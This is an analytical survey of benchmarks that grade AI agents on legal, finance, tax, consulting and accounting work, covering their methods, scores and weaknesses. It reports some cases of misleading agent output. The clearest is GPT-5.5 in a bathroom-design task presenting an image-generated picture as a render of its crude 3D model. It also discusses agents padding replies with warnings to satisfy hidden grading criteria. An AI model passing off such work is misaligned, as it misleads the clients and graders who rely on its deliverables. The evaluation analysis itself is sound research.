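In one of the 500 contract tasks, the agent works for one of two companies negotiating a services agreement. They have exchanged several drafts, and the other company has just returned the agreement with new demands. The agent has the earlier drafts, emails recording past concessions, and a playbook listing the terms its company will accept. Grupen and colleagues expect the agent to accept the points on which the companies now agree, keep negotiating the penalties for poor service, reject a right to cancel after one bad month, and refer the choice of governing law to a senior colleague. The agent must then write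 the next redline and an internal list of open issues.

All-pass grading is harder to defend here than for the Crestview report. Whether a loan has a default clause is a fact, but lawyers can reasonably disagree about when to concede a point, and an agent that disagrees with the rubric on one such point fails the whole task. The agent also handles only one step of the negotiation, and nobody replies to its redline.

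RedlineBench covers more of the negotiation. The law firm Crosby launched it with the company micro1 in June 2026, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Crosby Starts Contract Benchmark, Launches Agent Research Group* (2026). In its three scenarios, a small software company negotiates with much larger customers over four alternating turns. Lawyers played both sides and wrote criteria for the edits they considered most important. At each turn, the agent receives the contract as the lawyers left it and returns its own redline, so any concessions it made in earlier turns don't carry over.

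RedlineBench gives partial credit. In micro1's results, which predate the current models, GPT-5.5 led with 50.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 47.3%. Every model did worst on the opening turn, where GPT-5.5 scored 30.3%, compared with 55% to 59% on later turns. Models met 80% to 99% of the criteria that called for accepting the other side's edit, but only 6% to 50% of those that called for rejecting it. micro1 interprets this as a bias towards agreement, but it could partly be inattention, because an agent that overlooks an edit accepts it by default.

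The models also rewrote more than they needed to. Their edits averaged 318 to 518 characters, compared with 101 for the lawyers, and long edits give the other side more to read and argue about.

A score of 50% is hard to interpret because the lawyers chose different edits from the same starting point. Grading one lawyer's redline against criteria written by another would show how many of the missed criteria reflect ordinary professional disagreement. Disagreement is a weaker explanation for misses on the opening turn, where the lawyers agreed most about what mattered.

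## GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and Agents' Last Exam: grading by comparison or by code

APEX-Agents, BankerToolBench and Harvey's LAB rely on an AI model to check outputs against a rubric. GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and Agents' Last Exam mostly do not. They also cover far more occupations, so only a small share of their tasks come from finance, consulting or law.

| Benchmark | Source of the tasks | Grader | Main score |
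| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPval | Work products from 44 occupations | Experts who compare the AI's work with a professional's | Share of comparisons the AI wins or ties |
| Remote Labor Index | Finished freelance projects | People who decide whether a client would accept the AI's work | Share of projects accepted |
| Agents' Last Exam | Projects that experts have completed | Code, for most tasks | Share of tasks with full marks |

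### How OpenAI chose GDPval's tasks

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose its 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. In each sector, they looked for the five occupations with the highest total wages, leaving out any in which less than 60% of the tasks were digital. Retail trade has only four occupations on the final list.

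OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) covers lawyers, accountants and financial analysts, as well as pharmacists, film editors and concierges, but not management consultants. Each occupation has 30 tasks, for a total of 1,320, and OpenAI published five of the 30 for each. Concierges therefore count as much as lawyers in the overall score, and five public tasks are far too few to show which model is best at legal work.

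The task writers had an average of 14 years' experience and based the tasks on real work products, such as a legal brief or an engineering blueprint. Half of the public tasks take a professional five hours or more.

Agents have little to search through in GDPval, because the files they need come with the request. About a third of the public tasks have no files, and the median task has one, compared with an average of 166 files in an APEX-Agents world. The requests also explain where to find data and how to format the result. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed such details and cut the requests to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

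### Winning a comparison and passing a rubric

An expert from the same occupation grades each task by reading the request and ranking two or more deliverables without knowing which ones an AI produced. This takes over an hour on average. OpenAI ran each model three times per task and had three experts grade each output. The main score is the share of comparisons in which experts judged the AI's work better than the professional's (a win) or equally good (a tie).

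A win-or-tie rate can differ greatly from an all-pass rate on the same work. Suppose an agent and an analyst each write a memo, and a rubric lists everything the memo must contain:

| Agent's memo | Analyst's memo | Comparison | All-pass grading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One error | Three errors of the same size | The agent wins | The agent fails |
| No errors | No errors and a clearer explanation | The agent loses | The agent passes |

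Comparing the agent's memo with an analyst's shows whether a manager would do better with the agent's, while all-pass grading shows whether the memo meets a fixed standard, which the analyst might also miss. A win-or-tie rate includes a human baseline, which most rubric benchmarks lack. But even a score of 100% would only mean that, on every task, the agent's work was at least as good as one professional's attempt, which could contain mistakes.

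A score of 50% is also slightly below parity. If an agent and a professional are equally good and tie 10% of the time, each wins 45% of the comparisons, so the agent's win-or-tie rate is 55%.

Many of the deliverables that lost were still usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. In another 23%, the expert considered the AI's version better. The remaining 48% or so were for work that was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. GPT-5's win rate was 39.0%, so if the sample was typical, about 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use, including about 2% that were catastrophic.

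The experts' opinions varied, with 23% preferring the losing version and two experts agreeing on a comparison only 71% of the time. A single verdict therefore isn't very reliable, but averaging over hundreds of comparisons removes much of the noise. The comparisons also weren't perfectly blind, since Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

Appearance affects the results too. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score at launch, 47.6%, and did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues eliminated the squares with a general prompt telling the model to check its files visually, which also raised its win rate by five percentage points. Clients care about presentation, but an expert comparing two polished workbooks may overlook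 a hard-coded total, as the bankers did in BankerToolBench's blind test.

The September 2025 results cover only models that developers have since replaced, so they are weak evidence about current agents. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, which uses an AI model to compare the deliverables and converts the results into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. These ratings rank the models but don't by themselves show how often a model matches a professional. Mercor has also added new tasks to GDPval.

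### How often an agent must win to save time

OpenAI reported that models could complete GDPval tasks about 100 times faster and cheaper than experts. That figure leaves out the time an expert needs to check the result. Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated the time for an expert who tries the model once, reviews its output, and does the whole task again if the output isn't good enough:

Expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

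M is the model's time, R is the review time, w is the model's win rate, and H is the time the expert needs without AI. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than an expert, so M was about 4.5 minutes:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

That is 1.12 times faster than working without AI. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the expert would take longer than working without AI. At GPT-5's speed, a model has to win more than about 28% of the time to save the expert time, because (4.5 + 109) / 404 = 0.28.

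The formula is too pessimistic in assuming that an expert starts again after every losing deliverable, since many could be repaired. It also leaves out the cost of serious mistakes that the reviewer misses, which makes it too optimistic.

### The Remote Labor Index and the reasonable client

The Remote Labor Index uses projects that freelancers had already finished, mostly for paying clients. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. Each of the 240 projects in the benchmark has a written brief, the input files and the freelancer's deliverable. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

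Scale AI, which developed the Remote Labor Index with the Center for AI Safety, chose freelance projects because they are self-contained and come with a clear brief and a price. Such projects are easy to turn into test tasks, but they are less like a junior banker's work, which usually depends on earlier drafts and a team's habits.

Three evaluators compare the agent's deliverable with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. The agent's version must satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's, although evaluators forgive minor flaws that both share. Mazeika and colleagues first tried rubrics for each project but found that a design could meet the listed criteria and still look unprofessional.

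The automation rate, the share of projects on which the agent's work is acceptable, is therefore also a kind of win-or-tie rate. Yet GPT-5 won 39.0% of the time on GDPval and scored only 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, which came out a month later. The index's evaluators knew which deliverable was the freelancer's, and that may have made them stricter. But the gap is probably due mainly to the type of work, since GPT-5 was much better at writing reports than at producing animations.

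### Why so many of the projects are visual

Mazeika and colleagues included only work that people could view in a web browser and judge immediately. They excluded projects that required contact with a client or a team. They also excluded most legal work because the files contained personal information, and content writing because AI could already do many of those projects.

The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 work categories and consists mostly of design and media work. Video, computer-aided design and graphic design are among the largest categories. Management consulting and corporate law are included but make up a small part of the set.

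These choices probably lower the score, since the excluded writing projects would have been among the easiest for an agent. Mazeika and colleagues argue that their mix of projects is closer to real freelance work than that of earlier benchmarks. But they compared it with the list of Upwork categories, not the number of jobs in each category, and they acknowledge that jobs are more concentrated in software. The automation rate therefore doesn't estimate the share of all freelance work that AI can do, and it is even less informative about work in law firms and banks.

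The grading method also suits visual work better. Evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on a deliverable and could stop as soon as they found a serious flaw. That is long enough to notice that a video lasts eight seconds instead of eight minutes, but an error in a buyout model can take much longer to find.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this shows little when almost every project fails. Two people who each accepted 2.5% of the projects at random would agree 95% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They reviewed every accepted deliverable and found no wrongful rejections in a sample of 50 projects. But a sample that small can't rule out a wrongful rejection rate as high as 5.8%, more than twice the best score at launch.

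### From 2.5% to 15.8% in under a year

The best automation rate has risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these results:

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects accepted out of 240 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best at launch, October 2025 (Manus) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Previous leader (Claude Opus 4.6) | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
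| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports a top score of 16.1% in July 2026, a difference of less than one project. These results include no GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models, so current agents can probably do more.

Better models account for only part of the increase, because the agents also had far more resources. At launch, an average run cost $2.34, and the computer-use agents had a default time limit of one hour. For the 2026 results, agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a graphics processor if they needed one. A second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. The spending limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because it is priced higher. Running Fable 5 with the launch set-up would show how much of the gain came from the model.

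Those budgets are large compared with the $633 the freelancers charged on average. If every Fable 5 run reached its $150 limit, though most should stay below it, the agent runs would cost about $950 per accepted project ($150 divided by the 15.8% acceptance rate).

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. The researchers adjusted the judge until its average pass rate for four earlier models matched the human one, about 3%. On two newer models, it was more lenient than people. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for the human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human evaluators had.

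A bathroom design by GPT-5.5 shows how a judge can go wrong. The client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture that didn't come from the model. To notice this, a judge would have to inspect the 3D file in the right software. Rubric judges could have a similar problem if developers test them only on older AI models, whose mistakes are easier to see. Narrow criteria should reduce the problem, because they give the judge less freedom to reward a deliverable that merely looks good.

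Project length did not reliably predict difficulty for agents. Models' win rates on GDPval fell steadily as tasks got longer, but success rates on the Remote Labor Index stayed flat or rose slightly. Agents can do some work in minutes that takes a person hours, such as digital art, but they still fail at some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music.

### Turning a finished project into a program that grades

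Agents' Last Exam replaces human evaluators with code wherever possible. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) created it by asking professionals for projects that had taken them days or weeks. The team, led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released the benchmark in June 2026 with 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, and made 150 of the tasks public.

An expert submits a project description, the input files, the software, the finished output and a way to check that output. After a review, engineers write a program that sets up a virtual computer for the agent and grades whatever the agent leaves in the output folder. Other experts then check that the reference answer, which the agent can't access, is correct and that the program is neither too strict nor too lenient.

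In one finance task, the agent has to turn a company's annual filing into a structured table. The grading program compares each listed field with a correct value and gives credit if the agent's value is within that field's tolerance. Partial credit counts towards the agent's average score, but only full marks count as a pass.

Most tasks also have conditions that the agent must meet before it can earn any credit. In a manufacturing task, the agent writes instructions for a machine that cuts a metal part. The program first simulates the cutting and gives zero if the tool would collide with anything. If there is no collision, it compares the surface of the simulated part with the expert's:

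Score = 0.70 × (share within 0.3 mm) + 0.30 × (share within 2.0 mm)

If 80% of the surface is within 0.3 mm and all of it is within 2.0 mm, the score is 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 1.00 = 0.86. The agent doesn't have to follow the expert's cutting path, so different solutions can earn full marks.

Code grades the same output the same way every time, and anyone with the saved output can rerun the grading at almost no cost. An AI judge's verdicts can change when its developer updates the model. Sun and colleagues found that code grades 93.2% of the published types of task. An AI model helps grade the other 6.8%, mostly by answering narrow yes-or-no questions about images.

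Grading by code can also be harsh on incomplete work. In one music task, the agent had to transcribe a recording for orchestra. It exported a playable music file but didn't deliver the printed score or the required screenshot, so it scored zero before the program compared any notes. A client would be annoyed by the omissions but might still find the file useful.

### What code can't grade

The need for a checkable answer limits which tasks get into the benchmark. Sun and colleagues give "Design an RPG game with monsters" as an example of an unsuitable task. They would instead ask the agent to rebuild an existing game, so that a program can compare the result with the original. That tests many of the same technical skills but removes the decisions about what would make a good game. In its post *Agents' Last Exam* (9 June 2026), Snorkel AI, a data company that helps fund the benchmark, tells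 contributors that open-ended work with infinitely many valid outputs isn't suitable.

Code can often check only part of a professional task. One legal task requires the agent to calculate fees from a billing register under a set of rules. Code can check the total, but not advice on whether the client should dispute the bill. In a valuation, code can check that the result follows from the forecasts, but someone has to judge whether the forecasts are sensible.

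Experts can set a range of acceptable answers, and according to the June talk in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), any answer within the range gets full marks. This works well for measurements but less well for a company's value, which depends on forecasts that can reasonably differ, as in BankerToolBench's Uber task. Code also can't assess whether a memo puts the most important risk first or whether its tone suits an anxious client. One finance task, an equity research summary, uses an AI judge for part of the grade.

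### One task out of 38

The hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam had 38 tasks in June 2026. Of the 16 main combinations of model and harness in the paper, 12 passed none of the tasks and four passed one each, a pass rate of 2.6%. The average across all 16 was about 0.7%, which Sun and colleagues give as below 1%. Snorkel AI's post gave 2.6% as the average, but in the paper it is the best result.

The researchers put the hardest tasks in this tier so that the benchmark would remain difficult for years, and they run agents on new tasks to calibrate the difficulty. The figures below 1% therefore don't measure the share of professional work that agents can do. The outputs still had some value, since the best agent earned 12.8% of the available credit in this tier. Across all three tiers, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness had the highest pass rate, 24.0%.

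Business and legal tasks were easier than most. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 earned about 50% to 55% of the available credit on them, compared with less than 25% on education tasks.

Sun and colleagues conclude that a lack of specialist knowledge is the main obstacle, but their analysis of Claude Opus 4.7's failed runs gives this only limited support. They attribute 25% of the failures to gaps in such knowledge, 30% to a wrong strategy and 17% to giving up or leaving out part of the work. These percentages are uncertain, because an AI model classified the failures and it is hard to distinguish not knowing a field from choosing a poor method within it.

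Scores have risen considerably since June. The leading results on version 1.1, from Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* in late November 2026, were:

| Model | Pass rate | Average score with partial credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% |

Version 1.1 has a different set of 122 public tasks and seems somewhat easier. On the archived leaderboard for the original version, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, Opus 5.5 scored 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra 34.2%. Both models scored five to eight points higher on version 1.1. The increase from 24.0% to 38.2% on the original version is a better measure of progress, though developers could have trained on its public tasks. The team keeps more than 1,000 tasks private and plans to replace the public ones about every six months.

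Only two of the 122 tasks are in law, and 19 are in business and finance. The top four models are within four tasks of each other, so the ranking could easily change with another set of tasks. Snorkel AI doesn't break down the new scores by tier, so they don't show whether agents have made progress on the hardest work.

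## AA-Briefcase, GDPx and DAYJOB: Tax: scattered facts and unassigned problems

Requests in GDPval and Agents' Last Exam explain what the agent should produce and usually come with the files it needs. A junior professional often has to work from a one-line message from a manager, find facts in other people's emails, and identify the real problem, which the client hasn't noticed. Two benchmarks from 2026 imitate these conditions. AA-Briefcase scatters facts across thousands of chats, emails and meeting transcripts, and DAYJOB: Tax includes problems that nobody has told the agent to look for. GDPx, also from 2026, is mainly meant to be extremely difficult, and almost every model scored zero on its finance and legal tasks at launch.

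The best models scored low on all three benchmarks. The work may simply be hard, but the rubrics may also contain requirements that an agent couldn't reasonably guess, or the grading may give no credit for nearly finished work.

### A project spread over 25,000 messages

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) introduced the benchmark on 18 June. It has 91 tasks from four projects, in data science, product management, banking operations and heavy-industry strategy. Experts from companies including Google, McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group spent months developing them. Each project lasts several weeks, with up to five tasks a week. The deliverables include financial models, board presentations and design mock-ups.

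The projects have nearly 2,000 source files between them, including exports of more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. Some of the files contradict each other. In an invented example, a manager at a steel company asks for the northern plant's cost per tonne, for Thursday's board paper:

| What the agent reads | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| The cost export | $84 |
| The export, and a chat in which the plant's accountant points out that it counts $6 of freight twice | $78 |
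| Both of these, and a meeting transcript in which the board asks for costs without the $9 of depreciation | $69 |

A slide would look equally complete with any of the three figures, and nothing in the request indicates that the chat or the transcript matters. APEX-Agents 1.1 also puts clarifying facts in emails, but its answers are mostly short messages, while AA-Briefcase requires complete deliverables.

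The agent does each task in a separate run, which took Claude Opus 4.8 about 24 minutes, and it doesn't have its earlier submissions. A mistake in week two therefore can't carry over into the board paper in week five, as an employee's could. The benchmark tests whether agents can use several weeks of material, but not whether they can keep their own work consistent over several weeks.

Artificial Analysis marks each deliverable against rubric criteria as met or not met, then compares it with another model's deliverable, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation. It combines the results into a single Elo rating. The separate grades are meant to expose work that looks polished but is wrong.

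Presentation depends partly on whether agents view the files they make. Claude Fable 5 viewed images of its files 21 times per task on average, compared with about 0.1 times for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often submitted files it had never viewed. Checking probably helps, since a prompt to inspect files visually raised GPT-5's win rate on GDPval, but stronger models may also check more often.

### Why the best model completed about three tasks out of 91

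Claude Fable 5 had the highest rubric score at launch but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. All-pass grading isn't the main reason for this low rate, although it can make nearly complete work look poor, as it does on Harvey's benchmark. No model scored above 50% on the rubric on 31 of the 91 tasks, so a much more lenient pass standard would still have failed every model on about a third of the benchmark.

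Agents lose some points because the facts they need are scattered across files. Artificial Analysis identified the smallest set of files an agent would have to read to meet each criterion. Its top group of models, which met at least 30% of criteria on average, met about 55% of the criteria that required only the instructions and about 40% of those that required five or more files. If each extra file reduced the chance of success by the same proportion, that proportion would be at most about 6% (55% × 0.94⁵ ≈ 40%).

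These models failed 45% of the criteria that required no files beyond their instructions, a larger loss than the 15-point drop. That drop may also overstate the effect of scattering, because a criterion that requires five files usually requires more reasoning.

Weaker models most often missed relevant files, submitted unusable work or submitted nothing. Stronger models more often left out requirements. Some of the missed requirements were stated in the task and others were hidden in the files, but Artificial Analysis counts both in one category, so its breakdown doesn't show how many were hidden. Together with the scores on criteria that required no files, the breakdown suggests that incomplete work was a bigger problem than hidden requirements or strict grading.

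The finance benchmark *DeepFinance* (Sonwalkar, 2026) found similar problems with far fewer files. It tested agents on 21 private equity and investment banking tasks that take a professional 27.1 hours on average. Each task has about 19 files and 84 criteria. The best agent, which ran on GPT-6 Astra, met 57.6% of the criteria. Agents often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs. They also found important evidence without acting on it, which better search tools wouldn't fix. For instance, an agent might read that a company's largest customer is leaving and still include that customer's orders in its forecast.

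The 3% figure applies only to the June models. By early December, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* with a rating of 1811, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 1796 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 1781, though the margins of error of the first two overlap. Claude Opus 5, released in July, was 15th with 1653. On an ordinary Elo scale, the 158-point gap means Sonnet 5.5 would win about 71% of comparisons with Opus 5. The ratings show that newer models do better work, but they don't measure how many tasks the models complete.

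### Where consulting fits in

The heavy-industry strategy project in AA-Briefcase resembles a long consulting assignment. The scored tasks are all private, but Artificial Analysis published a fifth project, on due diligence, as an example. One of its deliverables is a market overview, a document junior consultants often write.

Other benchmarks include consulting as one of several jobs. Consulting makes up a third of Mercor's APEX-Agents. The extended version of an earlier Mercor benchmark, *The AI Productivity Index* (2025), covers management consultants, banking associates, corporate lawyers and primary care doctors. That test gives the model the source documents with the question, so the model has to analyse them but not find them.

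Agents' scores on consulting work depend heavily on the deliverable. Gemini 4 Neon scores 95.3% on the consulting tasks in APEX-Agents 1.1, few of which require it to produce a file. A consultant shouldn't expect the same success rate when asking it for a board presentation based on 500 messages.

### GDPx and its zeros in finance and law

SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, released *GDPx* on 1 November 2026. The benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including finance, law, quantitative trading, chip design, biology and cybersecurity. Fourteen specialised data companies helped make the tasks. Living Context contributed to the finance tasks and Chakra to the law tasks.

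Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that a benchmark for the best models should cover the fields where those models will be worth the most money. They think GDPval is wrong to choose occupations by their share of the economy, and they deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance. A GDPx score, high or low, would therefore reveal little about ordinary office work.

Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 12.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. In finance and law, nearly every model scored exactly zero. If the 11 fields count equally and Opus 5.5 scored zero in both of these, it averaged about 14.7% in the other nine.

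The low scores partly reflect how the tasks were chosen. Kan and colleagues wanted tasks to challenge the best models, and they stress how much expertise it takes to write a finance task that these models solve less than 20% of the time for the right reasons. A top score of 12% mostly confirms that the writers succeeded. The data companies also benefit, as Mercor and Handshake AI do, from showing that models still need expert help.

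The zeros in finance and law also depend on the pass standard. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that grading in these two fields is pass or fail by default, so nearly finished work could score zero. They also publish a ranking with partial credit because it gives more information about both fields.

A task that every model fails may also be faulty, like those with unsolvable criteria in Harvey's benchmark. The most direct way to rule this out would be to have an expert pass the task without seeing the answer.

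Refusals are a less likely explanation in finance and law. Some developers run safety classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests, which lower the scores of models such as Opus 5.5. But Kan and colleagues report that these classifiers intervene only in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (research on making AI systems behave as intended).

Scores rose quickly after the launch. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, about twice the score of GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Fable 5.2 was second with 16.4%. With 206 tasks, the margin of error on the top score is about five points, so the order of the top two could be due to chance.

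### Anna's condo and the deadline in August 2027

Requests in DAYJOB: Tax are incomplete in another way, because the client may not know what to ask. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (27 October 2026) describes a client, Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024. She wants to know whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes.

US homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. Suppose Anna had lived there continuously since 2020 and left on 31 August 2024:

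| Closing date | Start of the five-year period | Months she lived there in that period | Qualifies? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 October 2026 | 31 October 2021 | 34 | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | 31 January 2022 | 31 | Yes |
| 31 August 2027 | 31 August 2022 | 24 | Yes |
| 30 September 2027 | 30 September 2022 | 23 | No |

The agent correctly told Anna that both of her dates qualified, but it didn't mention that she would lose the exclusion if the sale was delayed past August 2027. If her profit were $250,000 and the tax rate 15%, that delay would cost her $37,500.

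OpenAI's Astra didn't mention the deadline in any of its five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus mentioned it in all five. A difference this consistent is unlikely to be luck, but it comes from a single task.

Both of Anna's dates are at least seven months before the deadline, so some advisers might leave the deadline out of a short reply. Many would mention it anyway, because buyers sometimes pull out and the warning takes only one sentence.

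In other assignments, the agent gets the wrong answer if it accepts what the client believes. The owner of a company that services industrial silos assumes the company operates only in Alabama, but a log of its crews shows work in five states. An agent that reads the log can see the company may have to file taxes in more than one state. Another assignment requires the agent to match a photograph of a handwritten receipt with spending records to work out the cost of goods sold.

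An agent that raises problems unasked can also make claims it should have checked. Opus 5.5, which noticed Anna's deadline without being asked, told a separating couple that they weren't legally married when they asked how to divide their retirement accounts. Surge AI classes this as an unverified assumption.

### What a 10.8% pass rate means in tax

DAYJOB: Tax has 50 of these assignments, called environments, in eight areas of tax practice. They contain 1,789 files in total, with a median of 30 per assignment and a maximum of 123. Tax experts wrote the assignments from real workflows, and each one went through three rounds of expert review.

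Claude Sonnet 5.5 led in October with 10.8%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 9.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 9.2%. These scores would match 27, 24 and 23 passes out of 250 if each assignment was run five times. The ranking of the three could easily change with another set of assignments.

An agent passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria, which is more forgiving than all-pass grading. With 40 criteria, it could miss two and still pass. If Anna's deadline were one of the 40, an agent could overlook it and pass, which would defeat much of the purpose of the task. Making certain criteria compulsory would prevent this.

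Even with the 95% threshold, an agent can do fairly complete work and still have a low pass rate. An agent with an independent 87.5% chance of meeting each of 40 criteria would pass about 11% of the time. Strict grading could therefore explain a good part of the low scores, and the criterion pass rate would show how much.

Calculation is probably not the main obstacle. In PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench*, models are given a US household's circumstances and calculate its taxes and benefits. In the results of 30 September 2026, GPT-6 Sol led with 95.0% exact matches, and Sonnet 5.5 scored 92.1%. Part of the gap between 92.1% and 10.8% arises because a tax file needs many correct results at once. A model that gets each of 18 figures right 92.1% of the time would get all 18 right only about 23% of the time. The rest of the gap more likely comes from finding the facts, resolving conflicts between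 records and noticing what the client missed.

### Rewarding initiative without rewarding padding

To reward an agent for raising a point nobody asked about, an expert has to decide in advance that the point matters and write a criterion for it. For Anna, the criterion could be that the reply warns her about losing the exclusion after August 2027. The agent never sees the criterion, so it has to notice the point without being told.

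The danger is that an agent can meet such criteria by mentioning everything it can think of. In an invented comparison, Anna might receive one of three replies:

| Reply | Deadline criterion | Use to Anna |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both dates qualify | Not met | She doesn't learn about the deadline |
| Both dates qualify, but the sale must close by the end of August 2027 | Met | She knows what to watch for |
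| Both dates qualify, followed by 30 warnings, with the deadline in 22nd place | Met | She may never read that far |

The rule against scattergunning in APEX-Agents 1.1 wouldn't catch the third reply, because its 30 warnings don't contradict one another. A check for false statements wouldn't catch it either if the warnings are all true. A judge comparing two replies could even favor the padded one by mistaking length for thoroughness, which is one of the qualities Artificial Analysis looks for when grading analysis in AA-Briefcase.

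Specific criteria limit the problem. A general reminder to check the residence rules wouldn't meet a criterion that requires the date, so the agent has to calculate it. The rubric could also require the deadline to be among the first few points, or deduct credit for warnings that don't apply to the client. Counting the other warnings in Opus's and Astra's replies would help show whether Opus recognised that the deadline was important or just listed more warnings.

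The experts who write criteria like these also need checking. A reviewer who already knows about the deadline can confirm that it is correct and that an agent could work it out, but can't say whether they would have thought of it themselves. A better check would be to give Anna's request to ten tax advisers who haven't seen the rubric. If nine mention the deadline, an agent that omits it has fallen short of normal practice, but if only three do, the criterion mostly reflects one expert's preference.

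## APEX-Accounting: how twelve accountants scored on similar tasks

In October 2026, Mercor published one of the few studies in which professionals took the same kind of test as the agents. Twelve licensed accountants did simplified tasks from APEX-Accounting, Mercor's accounting benchmark, and averaged about 37%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on every attempt. On the study's four tasks, at least, the gap is too large and consistent to be luck. But when Mercor had other experts redo 20 of the full tasks, their answers met almost every criterion, so 37% is a poor measure of what accountants can do in general.

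### Closing the books at ten invented companies

Mercor built APEX-Accounting with Ramp, which develops an AI platform for accountants, and released it on 31 July 2026. The benchmark covers the month-end close, when accountants check that a company's records for the month are complete and agree with one another. Each of its ten worlds is an invented company at month-end, with accounting software, spreadsheets and PDFs. The agent gets a short request with no list of files and answers with a message.

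Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) explain in *APEX-Accounting* that experts specified every file and kept a register of the contradictions they planted. Software then generated most of the files. In the published example, a law firm is closing its books for December 2024. The firm pays some costs on behalf of clients, and should record each one as an asset if the client will repay it and as an expense if not. The agent has to check whether the firm classified these costs correctly.

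The firm has wrongly recorded $23,500 in fees for outside lawyers as an expense. Its ledger of client costs and its main accounts both show a balance of $0. An agent using Muse Spark 1.1 found the bills but never opened the addendum that allows the firm to recover the money. The agent reported that the two balances matched, and it met 11 of the 24 criteria.

The main score is the criterion pass rate. Claude Fable 5 led in July with 56.4%, though it passed only 9.5% of tasks on a single attempt. In mid-November, Mercor listed Gemini 4 Argon first with 71.5%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 70.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 with 70.4%. The margins of error are nearly five points, so the three are effectively tied. The November scores aren't directly comparable to July's because the benchmark has shrunk from 160 tasks to 100. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* reports that the best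 models still complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

These scores would probably be much higher on ordinary bookkeeping. The experts originally wrote 599 tasks, but frontier models scored too high on them to be told apart. Mercor therefore tested three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and kept the ten worlds where they did worst on the hardest tasks.

Most of the remaining mistakes are reasoning errors. Benchek and colleagues classified 74 failures by the three leading models, and reasoning errors accounted for 59% to 79% of each model's failures. In one run, Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted.

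### Twelve accountants, four closes

*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes the October study, in which 12 certified public accountants each worked through four month-end closes. They had an average of about five and a half years' experience. For each close, they searched a company's files for the right numbers, did the calculations and filled in a table of results. They had no colleagues to ask and no prior knowledge of the companies.

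| | Accountants without AI | Claude Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | About 37% | 100% |
| Range of scores | 0% to about 90% | 100% on all 20 attempts |
| Time per attempt | Mostly 30 to 180 minutes | Under 10 minutes |
| Cost per criterion met | $10.35 | $0.21 |

Even the best accountant scored lower than Opus 5. Models took the lead only recently. GPT-4o scored close to zero on these tasks, OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 reached about 69%.

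The exact figures are less certain than the ranking. Twenty perfect attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14% on these four tasks, and they are weak evidence about other tasks. The 37% is also rough because it comes from only 12 accountants. If their individual averages had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way.

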